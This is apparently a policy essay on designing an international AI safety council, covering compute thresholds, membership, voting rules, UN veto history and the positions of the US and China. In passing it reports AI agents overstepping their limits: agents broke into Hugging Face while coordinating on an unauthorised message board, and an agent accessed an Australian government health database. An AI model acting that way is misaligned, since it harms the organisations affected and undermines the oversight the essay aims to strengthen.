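These are extrapolations, and either trend could change. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which would add three or four months to the two-year figure. Theft of the weights would shorten all of these times, as would AI that speeds up the search for better algorithms. The cost would delay some countries, but not the rich ones. xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost about $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts, and a Gulf state could pay for such a machine and supply its power.

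A club of the leading nations would therefore have two to four years before a country that starts with a hundredth of the compute could match their current models. The club would always cover the newest systems, because its members would keep building better ones in the meantime. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears. Unless defences have improved by the time the other country can build such a model, the club will only have delayed that danger.

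As algorithms improve, some dangerous systems would also need less compute to train than any fixed threshold. A system that needs 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would need fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in 2029, so a club that monitored only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would miss it, even on its own members' territory.

### The case for including everyone

Perhaps the best argument against a small club is that it counts only its own members' losses. If the gain from racing in the first example rose from 10 to 15, the two members would prefer to race, and they could do so without breaking any of the club's rules. Each would gain 15 and lose 12, ending up 3 better off, while ten states with no frontier AI would lose 12 each, or 120 altogether.

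Harm to outsiders has already occurred. On the day the UN Security Council discussed frontier AI in September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia has no frontier AI company, and in a council of only the United States and China, it would have had to ask Washington to raise the matter.

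Most countries have far less influence than Australia. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI, and only 24 have the kind suited to training advanced models, according to University of Oxford research described in Bug's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a Croatian article. The governments of less influential countries want both protection from other people's AI and access to it. A club of producers might protect them but ration their access.

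Few states have much say in AI governance at present. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes many AI frameworks but only a few states that take a continuous part in the important ones. Many more are interested. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI in 2026, compared with five four years earlier. Nabil favors the UN because it includes the developing countries that restricted groups such as the OECD leave out.

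Legitimacy also has practical uses. A government that did not help make the rules has less reason to write them into its own law, report incidents on its territory or turn away developers escaping regulation elsewhere. Each of the 24 countries with training compute is a possible haven. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand; China's embassy called the accusations unfounded. Whether or not they are true, renting a data centre abroad is easy enough that a club has to plan for it.

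States outside the agreement can also make members less willing to follow its rules. Downs and colleagues describe eleven international fisheries commissions whose rules many states broke, even rich ones that could easily have monitored their fleets. Governments saw little point in restraining their own fishermen when they expected other countries to let theirs ignore the rules. American and Chinese developers would surely make the same complaint about a competitor in an unregulated country.

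### What the middle powers have proposed

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a diplomatic text from September 2026, sets out much of this case. It lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They also say governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.

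The institution they want UN members to explore would set and verify standards, and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the call with Finland's president, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea the same day.

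The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times points out that it does not say which thresholds would trigger a meeting. India did not sign either. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some of the absent governments may prefer to lead their own initiative, as Britain plans to do at the G20. That seems a fair reading of Britain and France, but it does not fit the United States, whose president rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week.

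Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, thought such calls were too weak. He heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. He wants every country to license AI developers, hold them liable for harm and bar those that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market. Middle powers could do this without anyone's permission. The European Union's market gives it some leverage over American companies, and several large markets that shared a licence would have more. The risk for the middle powers is that the companies, or the US government, would test their resolve by withholding the best models.

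Every UN member can already use two newer bodies, which the General Assembly created in 2025. One is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others that was first held in Geneva in July 2026. The other is a scientific panel that assesses the evidence but does not prescribe policy. The panel published its first thematic brief, on the loss of human control, on the day of the leaders' call. In it, the panel described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated their break-in at Hugging Face through an unauthorised message board, and warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Neither body can order anything. But China can more easily accept an account of what went wrong at an American company from a UN panel than from the US government, and the US would more easily accept an account of an accident in China from the panel than from the Chinese government.

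The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, has tried to work out what nearly all governments could accept. Free Press Journal describes its proposed compact, launched in Geneva in July 2026, as covering AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that escape control. Extra safety measures would begin at around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. Developers would test models before release and report serious incidents, including the theft of model weights, within about 72 hours. Sundeep Waslekar, the compact's principal author, says it is not meant to create a global regulator. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the compact is fairly shallow, because several governments already require or encourage something similar. That makes it a plausible universal minimum, but it would not slow a race.

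### A core that others can join

The agreement could start with a small core of states and let others join on published terms. The Geneva Conventions grew in roughly this way, from twelve signatories in 1864 to every state today. An agreement that was universal from the start would probably be too weak to restrain the leading states, and a closed club would no longer cover enough states within a few years.

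The core states have a reason to recruit others. In the first example, with a racing gain of 10 and a club of two, a third state that stops racing gives up 10 and saves itself 6, so joining leaves it 4 worse off. Its restraint also saves the two existing members 6 each. They can give it benefits worth 5 and still be 7 better off between them. These benefits could include chips, model access or help with cyber defence, which the club can withhold from outsiders, unlike the benefits of a safer world. The drawback is that the prospect of compensation gives other states a reason to start racing.

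Countries without frontier AI are not in the race, so they give up little by joining. The core mainly needs them to promise not to become havens, which means registering large data centres and refusing developers who have not passed the required tests. The regulation of oil tankers, which Downs and colleagues discuss, is an encouraging precedent. For more than twenty years, states limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and tankers exceeded the limits many times over. In 1978 states began requiring separate ballast tanks instead. Ports could bar or detain a tanker without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

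A country with many AI users can demand a certificate from any developer who wants to do business there, wherever the training took place. This works for a company that sells access to its model, but it does little about open-weight models, which people can download and run without dealing with the developer. For those, the core states have to act before publication, in the country where the training happens.

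Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) created an open group of this kind on 9 November 2026. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the governments of France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed with ten AI companies. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Other states and companies can still sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). This gives the group some influence over frontier AI development in the United States, even without the American government.

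The call is open to others, but the states it most needs, the United States and China, have not joined, and neither have Google and Meta. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks enforcement power, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. The signatory governments also have little to offer that outsiders lack. The call could still supply testing standards that a stronger core group later adopted.

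A better core would have to settle early how new states get seats. If the founders name the permanent members, they repeat the UN Security Council's problem of a list that stays fixed after the conditions behind it have changed. If they give a seat to any state whose developers pass a certain compute threshold, they reward countries for racing to reach it. It would be safer to let states sign up to the rules before they get a seat, and to reserve some seats for countries that supply chips, host data centres or use a great deal of AI without training it. The founders would also do well to publish a draft and take it to the Global Dialogue before they fix the terms, because states that join later would otherwise have to accept rules they had no say in.

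The core should admit the 24 countries with training compute before the other 169 or so, because those 24 are the possible havens, and it should start with the ones that have the most chips. If the estimates above are roughly right, it would have two to four years from the first dangerous system to bring in all 24.

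## How the council would decide

Each state that joins the core adds a vote and perhaps another way to block a decision. The founders would have to choose a voting rule before knowing which cases would come up, and the states they most need would judge any rule by whether others could use it against them.

### Four possible rules

The United States and China would accept a veto for each leading state more readily than any other rule, because the council could then not bind either country against its will. Middle powers would like the rule much less, since they would have to obey decisions they could not stop. The rule would also fail whenever a leading state was itself the problem, because that state could block any action against it.

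Under consensus, the chair asks whether anyone objects and adopts the text if nobody does, so any member can block it. Small states like this because their objection counts as much as a large state's, and large states accept it because nobody can outvote them. The result is usually a text that requires little, or no text. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, let any member of its council block action, which led to gridlock, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the UN Security Council.

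Under a qualified-majority rule, a proposal needs more than half of the votes but not all of them, such as four of five. Middle powers would gain the most. The United States and China might accept the rule for small matters, such as the agenda or the methods for testing models, but probably not for an order to stop a training run. The majority would have to enforce such an order inside a country that had voted against it, and that country could ignore the order or leave the council.

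Weighted votes give some members more say than others. If votes were proportional to compute, the United States would have about 75%, China 15% and everyone else 10%. The United States could pass anything alone unless the threshold were above 75%, and China could block a proposal alone only if the threshold were above 85%. China would be unlikely to join without that power, but a threshold above 85% would give both countries a veto. The International Monetary Fund is somewhat similar. Its biggest decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States can block them because it holds about 16%.

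Founders could choose the voting weights so that neither the United States nor China had a veto. If each held 30% of the votes, the other members shared 40%, and a proposal needed 65% to pass, the council could overrule one of the two only with the other's support and seven-eighths of the remaining votes. That would be rare, but I doubt either government would accept even a small chance of it on a question it considered vital. Guerreschi's *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* proposes extra weight for richer, more populous and more powerful states until poorer ones catch up in literacy and internet access. India and the United States would gain from different versions of that formula.

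### Five members and a probability of 0.8

Suppose a council has five members, and each agrees to a given proposal with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Any of the five could be the only one to refuse, so the chance of exactly one refusal is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 41%. The chance of at least four votes is therefore about 74%.

| Votes needed | Chance that a proposal passes |
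|---|---|
| All five | 33% |
| Four of five, including both the United States and China | 57% |
| Any four of five | 74% |
| Any three of five | 94% |

The chance of unanimity falls as the council grows, to 11% with ten members and below 1% with the G20's 21 members.

Real governments do not decide independently, though. Suppose three of the five are allies who always vote together, the other two also vote together, and each camp independently approves 80% of proposals. All five would then approve 64% of proposals. A four-fifths rule would be no easier to satisfy than unanimity, because a refusal by either camp would remove at least two votes. Under a simple majority, the three allies would decide everything.

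Rivalry can instead make members less likely to refuse the same proposals. One member might favor tighter controls on AI chips because they hurt another. In the extreme case, the five members take turns being the only one to refuse. Each member still agrees to 80% of proposals, but every proposal gets four votes and none passes unanimously. The founders therefore learn little from how often each member agrees unless they also know which members tend to refuse together.

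The UN Security Council's members vote in camps. From 2007 to the end of 2025, China cast 15 vetoes, all with Russia, according to Security Council Report. Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. But China has often abstained when Russia vetoed alone, including on Syria and on weapons in outer space.

### What permanent members have done with the veto

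The table below comes from *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), which counts vetoes up to 7 April 2026. It leaves out two vetoes cast in private meetings whose records do not name the member responsible.

| Permanent member | Vetoes | Of these, against new UN members | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 156 | 51 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
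| China | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 320 | 60 | 88 |

At least three more vetoes have followed, bringing the total to at least 323. Russia and China both vetoed a draft resolution on Iran on 17 September 2026, and Russia vetoed one on Western Sahara on 30 October.

Permanent members have used the veto most when they were outnumbered. In the UN's first two decades, when most of its members leaned towards the West, the Soviet Union vetoed often and the United States never did. After decolonisation changed the membership, the United States cast its first veto in March 1970, and it has cast more than any other country since then, most often to protect Israel. In the 1990s, when the permanent members got on unusually well, vetoes stopped only ten draft resolutions. Between 2015 and 2024 they stopped 37, more than in the previous 25 years. A state that expects to be in the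 minority on an AI council will therefore insist on a veto. China would be in that position if the council were full of American allies.

Permanent members have also used the veto to shield themselves. In December 1989 the United States, Britain and France vetoed a condemnation of the American invasion of Panama. Russia vetoed a draft in 2014 that declared its planned referendum in Crimea invalid, and another in February 2022 on its invasion of Ukraine. A member may not need to cast a veto at all. After American forces removed Venezuela's president in January 2026, Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast February 2026* (2026) described the Council's response as "muted". It is hard to say how far the prospect of a veto explains that response, because nobody keeps a full record of the drafts that governments never put forward.

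The UN Charter requires Security Council members to abstain from some votes on disputes to which they are parties, but this rule has had little effect even where it applies. Security Council Report cites eight cases of members obeying it between 1946 and 1951, and one scholar's count of 16 cases of members ignoring it between 1952 and 1990. Each member in effect decides for itself whether it is a party to the dispute. If an AI council wanted an accused state to abstain, someone other than that state would have to decide when the rule applied.

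### The price of keeping great powers inside

Defenders of the veto reply that without it there would be no UN worth having. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed on it at Yalta in February 1945. When smaller states attacked it at the San Francisco conference later that year, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy. The founders had watched the League of Nations falter without the United States. They also thought that great powers should be able to block enforcement that might involve their own armies, and that a veto would keep the UN out of conflicts with any great power.

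This is largely right about how to get the United States and China to join, but they may not need a veto over everything. A government that would never let others halt its training runs might let a majority order a study, publish test results or call an emergency meeting. The founders should settle the limits of the veto at the start, because a veto is very hard to remove later. Amending the UN Charter, for example, requires ratification by all five permanent members, so any one of them can block an amendment that would end the veto.

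Attempts to persuade the permanent members to limit their vetoes haven't achieved much either. France and Mexico have asked them not to use their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states support the proposal, but France is the only permanent member that does. A similar code of conduct has the support of 130 member states, including France and Britain. Neither country has cast a veto since 1989, so the code didn't require them to change how they vote.

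Since 2022 the General Assembly has also met to discuss every veto, normally within ten working days. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that it debated the September 2026 veto on Iran on 1 October. Vetoing members have generally attended to explain their votes. Even so, seven drafts were vetoed in 2024, the most since 1986. Requiring members of an AI council to explain vetoes before a wider assembly would be a small burden and would let middle powers be heard, but the vetoed decision would remain blocked.

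### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to do without a veto in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority to control all dangerous atomic activity worldwide. Guerreschi describes a governing body of eleven states, modelled on the UN Security Council but without its veto. Baruch cared most about penalties, and he did not want a state that secretly built bombs to be able to block its own punishment.

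The Soviet Union objected to the order of events as well as to the voting. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while Soviet scientists would have to stop before they had built one. Foreign inspectors would also enter a very closed country. The United States could count on most of the votes, so without a veto, the Soviet Union would have to let an American-led majority make decisions about its industry. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and keeping the UN Security Council veto.

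In December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a UN Security Council resolution endorsing the commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its first atomic bomb.

Guerreschi blames the veto for the failure and suggests that an AI treaty should start without requiring every great power's approval, much as the US Constitution took effect after nine of the thirteen states ratified it. The veto looks to me more like a symptom, because without it the Soviet Union could still have refused to sign and kept building its bomb. Nine states could also form a working union by themselves, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would cover hardly any frontier AI.

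Baruch asked the Soviet Union, which was behind, to stop first and to trust a majority it did not control. An AI council that removed the veto on penalties while the United States kept a long lead would ask much the same of China. Removing the veto might be more acceptable if inspections of both countries' developers began on the same day and neither country could count on a majority.

### Four meetings on AI

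The UN Security Council has held four formal meetings on AI, and none of them adopted a resolution or a joint statement.

| Date | Convened by | Briefers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | UN Secretary-General António Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Guterres; Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University |
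| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |

At the 2023 meeting, Yi suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI, and Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. The Council set up neither. In 2024, Li proposed a multilateral research institute, and LeCun said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024). Russia opposed treating AI as a separate subject for the Council.

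South Korea's president chaired the 2025 debate, and many of the speakers came from outside the Council's fifteen members. Bengio warned that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Poland's president wanted the Council to lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict, and the United States rejected centralised international control.

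The 2026 meeting was the first to deal specifically with the safety of increasingly capable AI. Bengio told ambassadors that AI agents had already done things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that the companies could slow down if they chose to (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). China called for closer cooperation, and the United States again refused any global structure. The meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development (RMF24, *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*).

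The nearest thing to a result came from outside these meetings, in October 2024, when the Council adopted a statement drafted by Switzerland that promised to consider scientific advances more systematically. It is the only Council statement that Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists under AI. According to *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister who chaired the 2026 meeting, later called it a first step in a regulatory effort that would take time but was irreversible. It is too early to tell whether the effort is irreversible, but it will surely take time.

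### Acting in time

According to Barrot, the break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026. The company's timeline lists about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, according to Stanciuc. The UN Security Council discussed the break-in 72 days after it ended.

France had chosen a week when many ministers were in New York, so the delay does not show how fast the Council can move. In February 2022 it voted on a Ukraine resolution the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion, but Russia vetoed the resolution. An AI council could presumably also meet within a day. But the agents averaged about 3,500 actions a day, so a similar incident could do most of its damage before ministers had agreed on a text. Political members are better suited to deciding in advance who may act, and how far they may go, than to managing an incident.

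An AI council would need a technical secretariat. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, the UN Security Council has no regular access to technical expertise on AI, and its permanent members lack the agreement needed to create a dedicated body under it. The founders of an AI council would do better to write the secretariat into the treaty than to leave it for a later vote.

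Some of the council's work should not need a vote. The secretariat could receive incident reports around the clock, classify them, warn the operators of threatened systems, develop tests and call the members together. Bengio and Altman asked for parts of this at the 2026 meeting. Xinhua reported that Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, and Altman wanted secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about new threats. Members would still make the decisions that could seriously harm a government's interests, above all halting a training run and imposing penalties.

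Technical thresholds are an intermediate case. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a single veto can end an emergency change to the compute limits after thirty days. The founders could instead let the change stand unless a majority voted to reverse it, so that no member could remove the new limit by veto. The United States and China would probably insist on narrow bounds for such changes, perhaps allowing the secretariat to lower a testing threshold but not to ban a class of models.

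The default when the council can't agree matters just as much for the secretariat's survival. In October 2026 the UN Security Council had two draft resolutions to extend its 35-year-old peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, an American one until April 2027 and a Russian one until October 2027. Russia vetoed the American draft, the Russian draft got only three votes, and the mission's mandate ran out the next day, according to *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026).

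Expert panels are vulnerable in the same way. The draft on Iran that Russia and China vetoed in September 2026 would have renewed a panel that monitors sanctions. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the two countries had already rejected eight candidates for the panel, and that members could not agree on who would chair their committees, so the Iran committee could do no work. A Russian veto in March 2024 ended 14 years of expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea. Britain accuses Russia of using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, so in its view the veto removed experts who could report on Russia's own conduct.

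An AI secretariat would therefore need a mandate that does not expire, several years of funding in advance, a director who hires the staff, and chairs that rotate automatically. Even then, a determined member could find a way to obstruct it. At the World Trade Organization, a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States still stopped the organisation's appeals body from functioning in 2019 by blocking the appointment of new judges.

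The American and Chinese governments would also want to know whose citizens worked in the secretariat. It might reassure them to have one deputy director from each country, both able to see every report but not to suppress any. But incident reports often describe security holes before anyone has fixed them, and both governments employ people who would want to exploit these holes. The secretariat would have to send those details to the affected operators first and give the deputies the full report once the holes were fixed.

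## The United States and China

A council without the United States would have no say over most frontier training. Without China, it could contain a dangerous capability for only about half a year, which is roughly how far Chinese developers trail. If either country were absent, the other would also find it harder to stay, because neither government could easily hold back its own companies while its rival's companies carried on.

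The US and Chinese governments publicly disagree about almost everything to do with an AI safety council, but they have begun to make small agreements with each other.

### The American case against a global regulator

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, and he contrasted "bureaucratic management" with national independence, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly much the same, and Kratsios repeated it to the Security Council the next day. Trump also announced that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", or SI. When American officials talk about SI, they mean AI in general, not the smarter-than-human systems that Scher and colleagues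 want to prohibit.

Much of the American argument rests on sovereignty. Kratsios told the Council that Americans' elected representatives will make rules for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people (Anews, *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence*, 2026). This is a serious objection to a council with real powers, because no voter can remove a global regulator. It is less convincing when the harm crosses a border. Australia can pass its own laws, but the company whose agent got into its health statistics answers mainly to American law.

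At an AI summit in India in February 2026, Kratsios argued that no country can realistically build everything itself, so real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology. He added that "America wants to help", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. For most countries, that would mean buying American technology. The offer became less clear in November, when Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

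The administration also argues that rules would hinder innovation. Kratsios told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", The Indian Express reported, and MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* describes his aim as "permissionless innovation". Trump compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change and said he would not stifle the technology's growth. An ill-informed regulator does write bad rules, but the developers don't fully understand their systems either, which was a large part of Bengio's warning to the Council.

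Trump says that the United States is far ahead of China in AI and that whoever wins the race wins outright. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blames AI-based attacks on Chinese models and says the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit Bessent's account. OpenAI's agents carried it out, and Delangue told the Security Council that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

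Some cooperation is still possible. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026). The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its members sign a declaration that is not binding. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, as Tanner and colleagues report, and Taiwan has endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement.

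Washington objects to a body with authority over American developers, and it has not claimed much authority over them itself. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers volunteer to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release, and expressly disclaims any licensing. Since the United States does not require its own companies to submit to tests, it is unlikely to let a council do so.

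### China's case for governance by consensus

At the September 2026 meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for nearly everything that Kratsios had refused. He wanted states to form a consensus-based global system of AI governance as soon as possible. It would include technical standards, better regulation and a way to respond to emergencies, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), a Russian article that draws on Politico's reporting. Fu said that development and security deserve equal weight.

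Consensus is attractive to China because the United States and its allies could not outvote it. But if every government had to approve each decision, they could probably agree on training courses and common vocabulary long before they agreed to stop anything.

Fu also accused "some major powers" of using monopoly and digital hegemony to preserve their technological superiority. He did not name the United States, but the target was clear. President Xi had said in July that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. From this point of view, an American-led safety council could be another way to decide who gets advanced technology.

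The charge has some merit. The United States restricts China's access to chips, and Bessent says openly that it must stay ahead. But China has an interest too, because a country in second place gains from rules that spread the technology and slow the leader.

China at least regulates algorithms and training data at home, and it requires labels on AI-generated content. These rules show that the government is willing to constrain its companies, but the labeling requirement does not address agents that escape from tests. China did not join the September call by 22 leaders, whose testing demands would have applied to Chinese developers as much as to American ones. Chinese officials have been much clearer about the need for a global system than about what a Chinese company would have to stop doing under it.

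### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, along with a thirteen-point action plan. WAICO is meant to widen access to AI, help poorer countries build their own capacity and close what Chinese officials call the global intelligence gap. Any sovereign state could join, whatever its political system.

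In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to measure how far WAICO differs from what already exists. They scored how much each of fifteen bodies and agreements emphasises certain principles, then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN's dialogue and scientific panel 0, and the European Union's AI Act −2. Only WAICO and an earlier Chinese initiative combined a clearly positive score with membership open to every state.

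The map depends on subtracting safety, which treats it as the opposite of development, although China's action plan lists both. Guey and colleagues also had to compare a founding announcement with finished laws, and announcements tend to be broad. Their other measure, which is harder to dispute, gave each body one point for each of five features: a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. In June 2026 WAICO scored one out of five, with no agreement on who would fund it or who would make its decisions.

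The following month, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish the organisation in Shanghai, according to Tanner and colleagues, and Russia supports it. In late 2026 it has a tentative headquarters there, but it still seems closer to an agreement than a working institution.

WAICO would make a poor AI council because it is designed to spread AI rather than restrain it, and the United States is very unlikely to join. It could still help such a council. If the United States and China ever agreed on a rule against sheltering developers who skip safety tests, China could propose it to WAICO's members, some of whom would be more willing to hear it from China than from the United States.

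### What is written and what was only said

President Biden and President Xi reached the oldest of the current understandings, on human control of nuclear weapons, in Lima in November 2024, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment is narrow, doesn't define control and has no means of verification. A general who approves whatever an AI system recommends would arguably comply. It also required little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But it showed that the two governments could agree on a written statement about AI.

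Trump and Xi went further at their Washington summit in September 2026. The White House fact sheet announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a separate channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides were discussing rogue AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

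The fact sheet left out most of what someone operating the channel would need to know. The White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. It also did not name the agencies in charge. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The next exchange was due by November, which The Korea Times took to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange was part of a summit that also had to deal with trade, Taiwan and fentanyl.

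That meeting took place on 19 November, and most of what is publicly known about its discussion of AI comes from American officials talking to reporters. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He told NBC that both thought at least minimal limits would be good, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). He also told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

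Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview the next day, and it came in two versions. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If a general launched an operation and drones then chose their own targets, that would break the first rule but not the second.

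China's official account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. In a separate paragraph, Trump proposes more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account uses the new term "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump and the ordinary Chinese word for AI when reporting Xi, although the White House had announced that both leaders would adopt the new term.

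| Date | Subject | Written | Only said |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | In both governments' accounts | |
| September 2026 | Dialogue on risks and benefits | In the White House fact sheet | |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | In the White House fact sheet, without operating details | Rogue agents and non-state cyberattacks as possible subjects |
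| November 2026 | Keeping AI under human control | In China's account, as Xi's position | |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | | By Trump, without definitions |
| November 2026 | Humans in military decisions | | By Bessent, in two versions |

The leaders were able to produce a text in Shenzhen when they wanted one. On the same day, Trump, Xi and President Putin issued a joint declaration on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risks, reproduced in Global Times' *Full text* (2026). It contains nothing on AI. The passage on courts describes the principle of state consent as being of "paramount importance", and governments that hold this view would surely want a veto on any AI council.

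### Could two become a council?

António Guterres has urged Washington and Beijing to manage shared dangers as the United States and the Soviet Union learned to during the Cold War. That history offers some encouragement. The superpowers set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and two months later signed a treaty with Britain that banned most nuclear tests and was open to other states. In 1967 they submitted identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which almost every country has since joined.

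The nuclear treaty, however, let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their weapons and barred most other members from acquiring any. An AI council would have to restrain its founders from the start. France and China stayed outside the nuclear treaty until 1992, partly because they did not want to follow rules written by the two superpowers. Middle powers might react the same way to an AI treaty drafted by the United States and China.

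The incident channel could grow more modestly, out of practical need. Each government would have to name an office, and the two would have to agree on what counts as an incident and decide what to report. Other countries could then use the same definitions, and Australia would have good reason to ask to do so. Britain, which already tests frontier models, could join early. A handful of states sharing reports in a common format would have the beginnings of a secretariat, even without a formal council.

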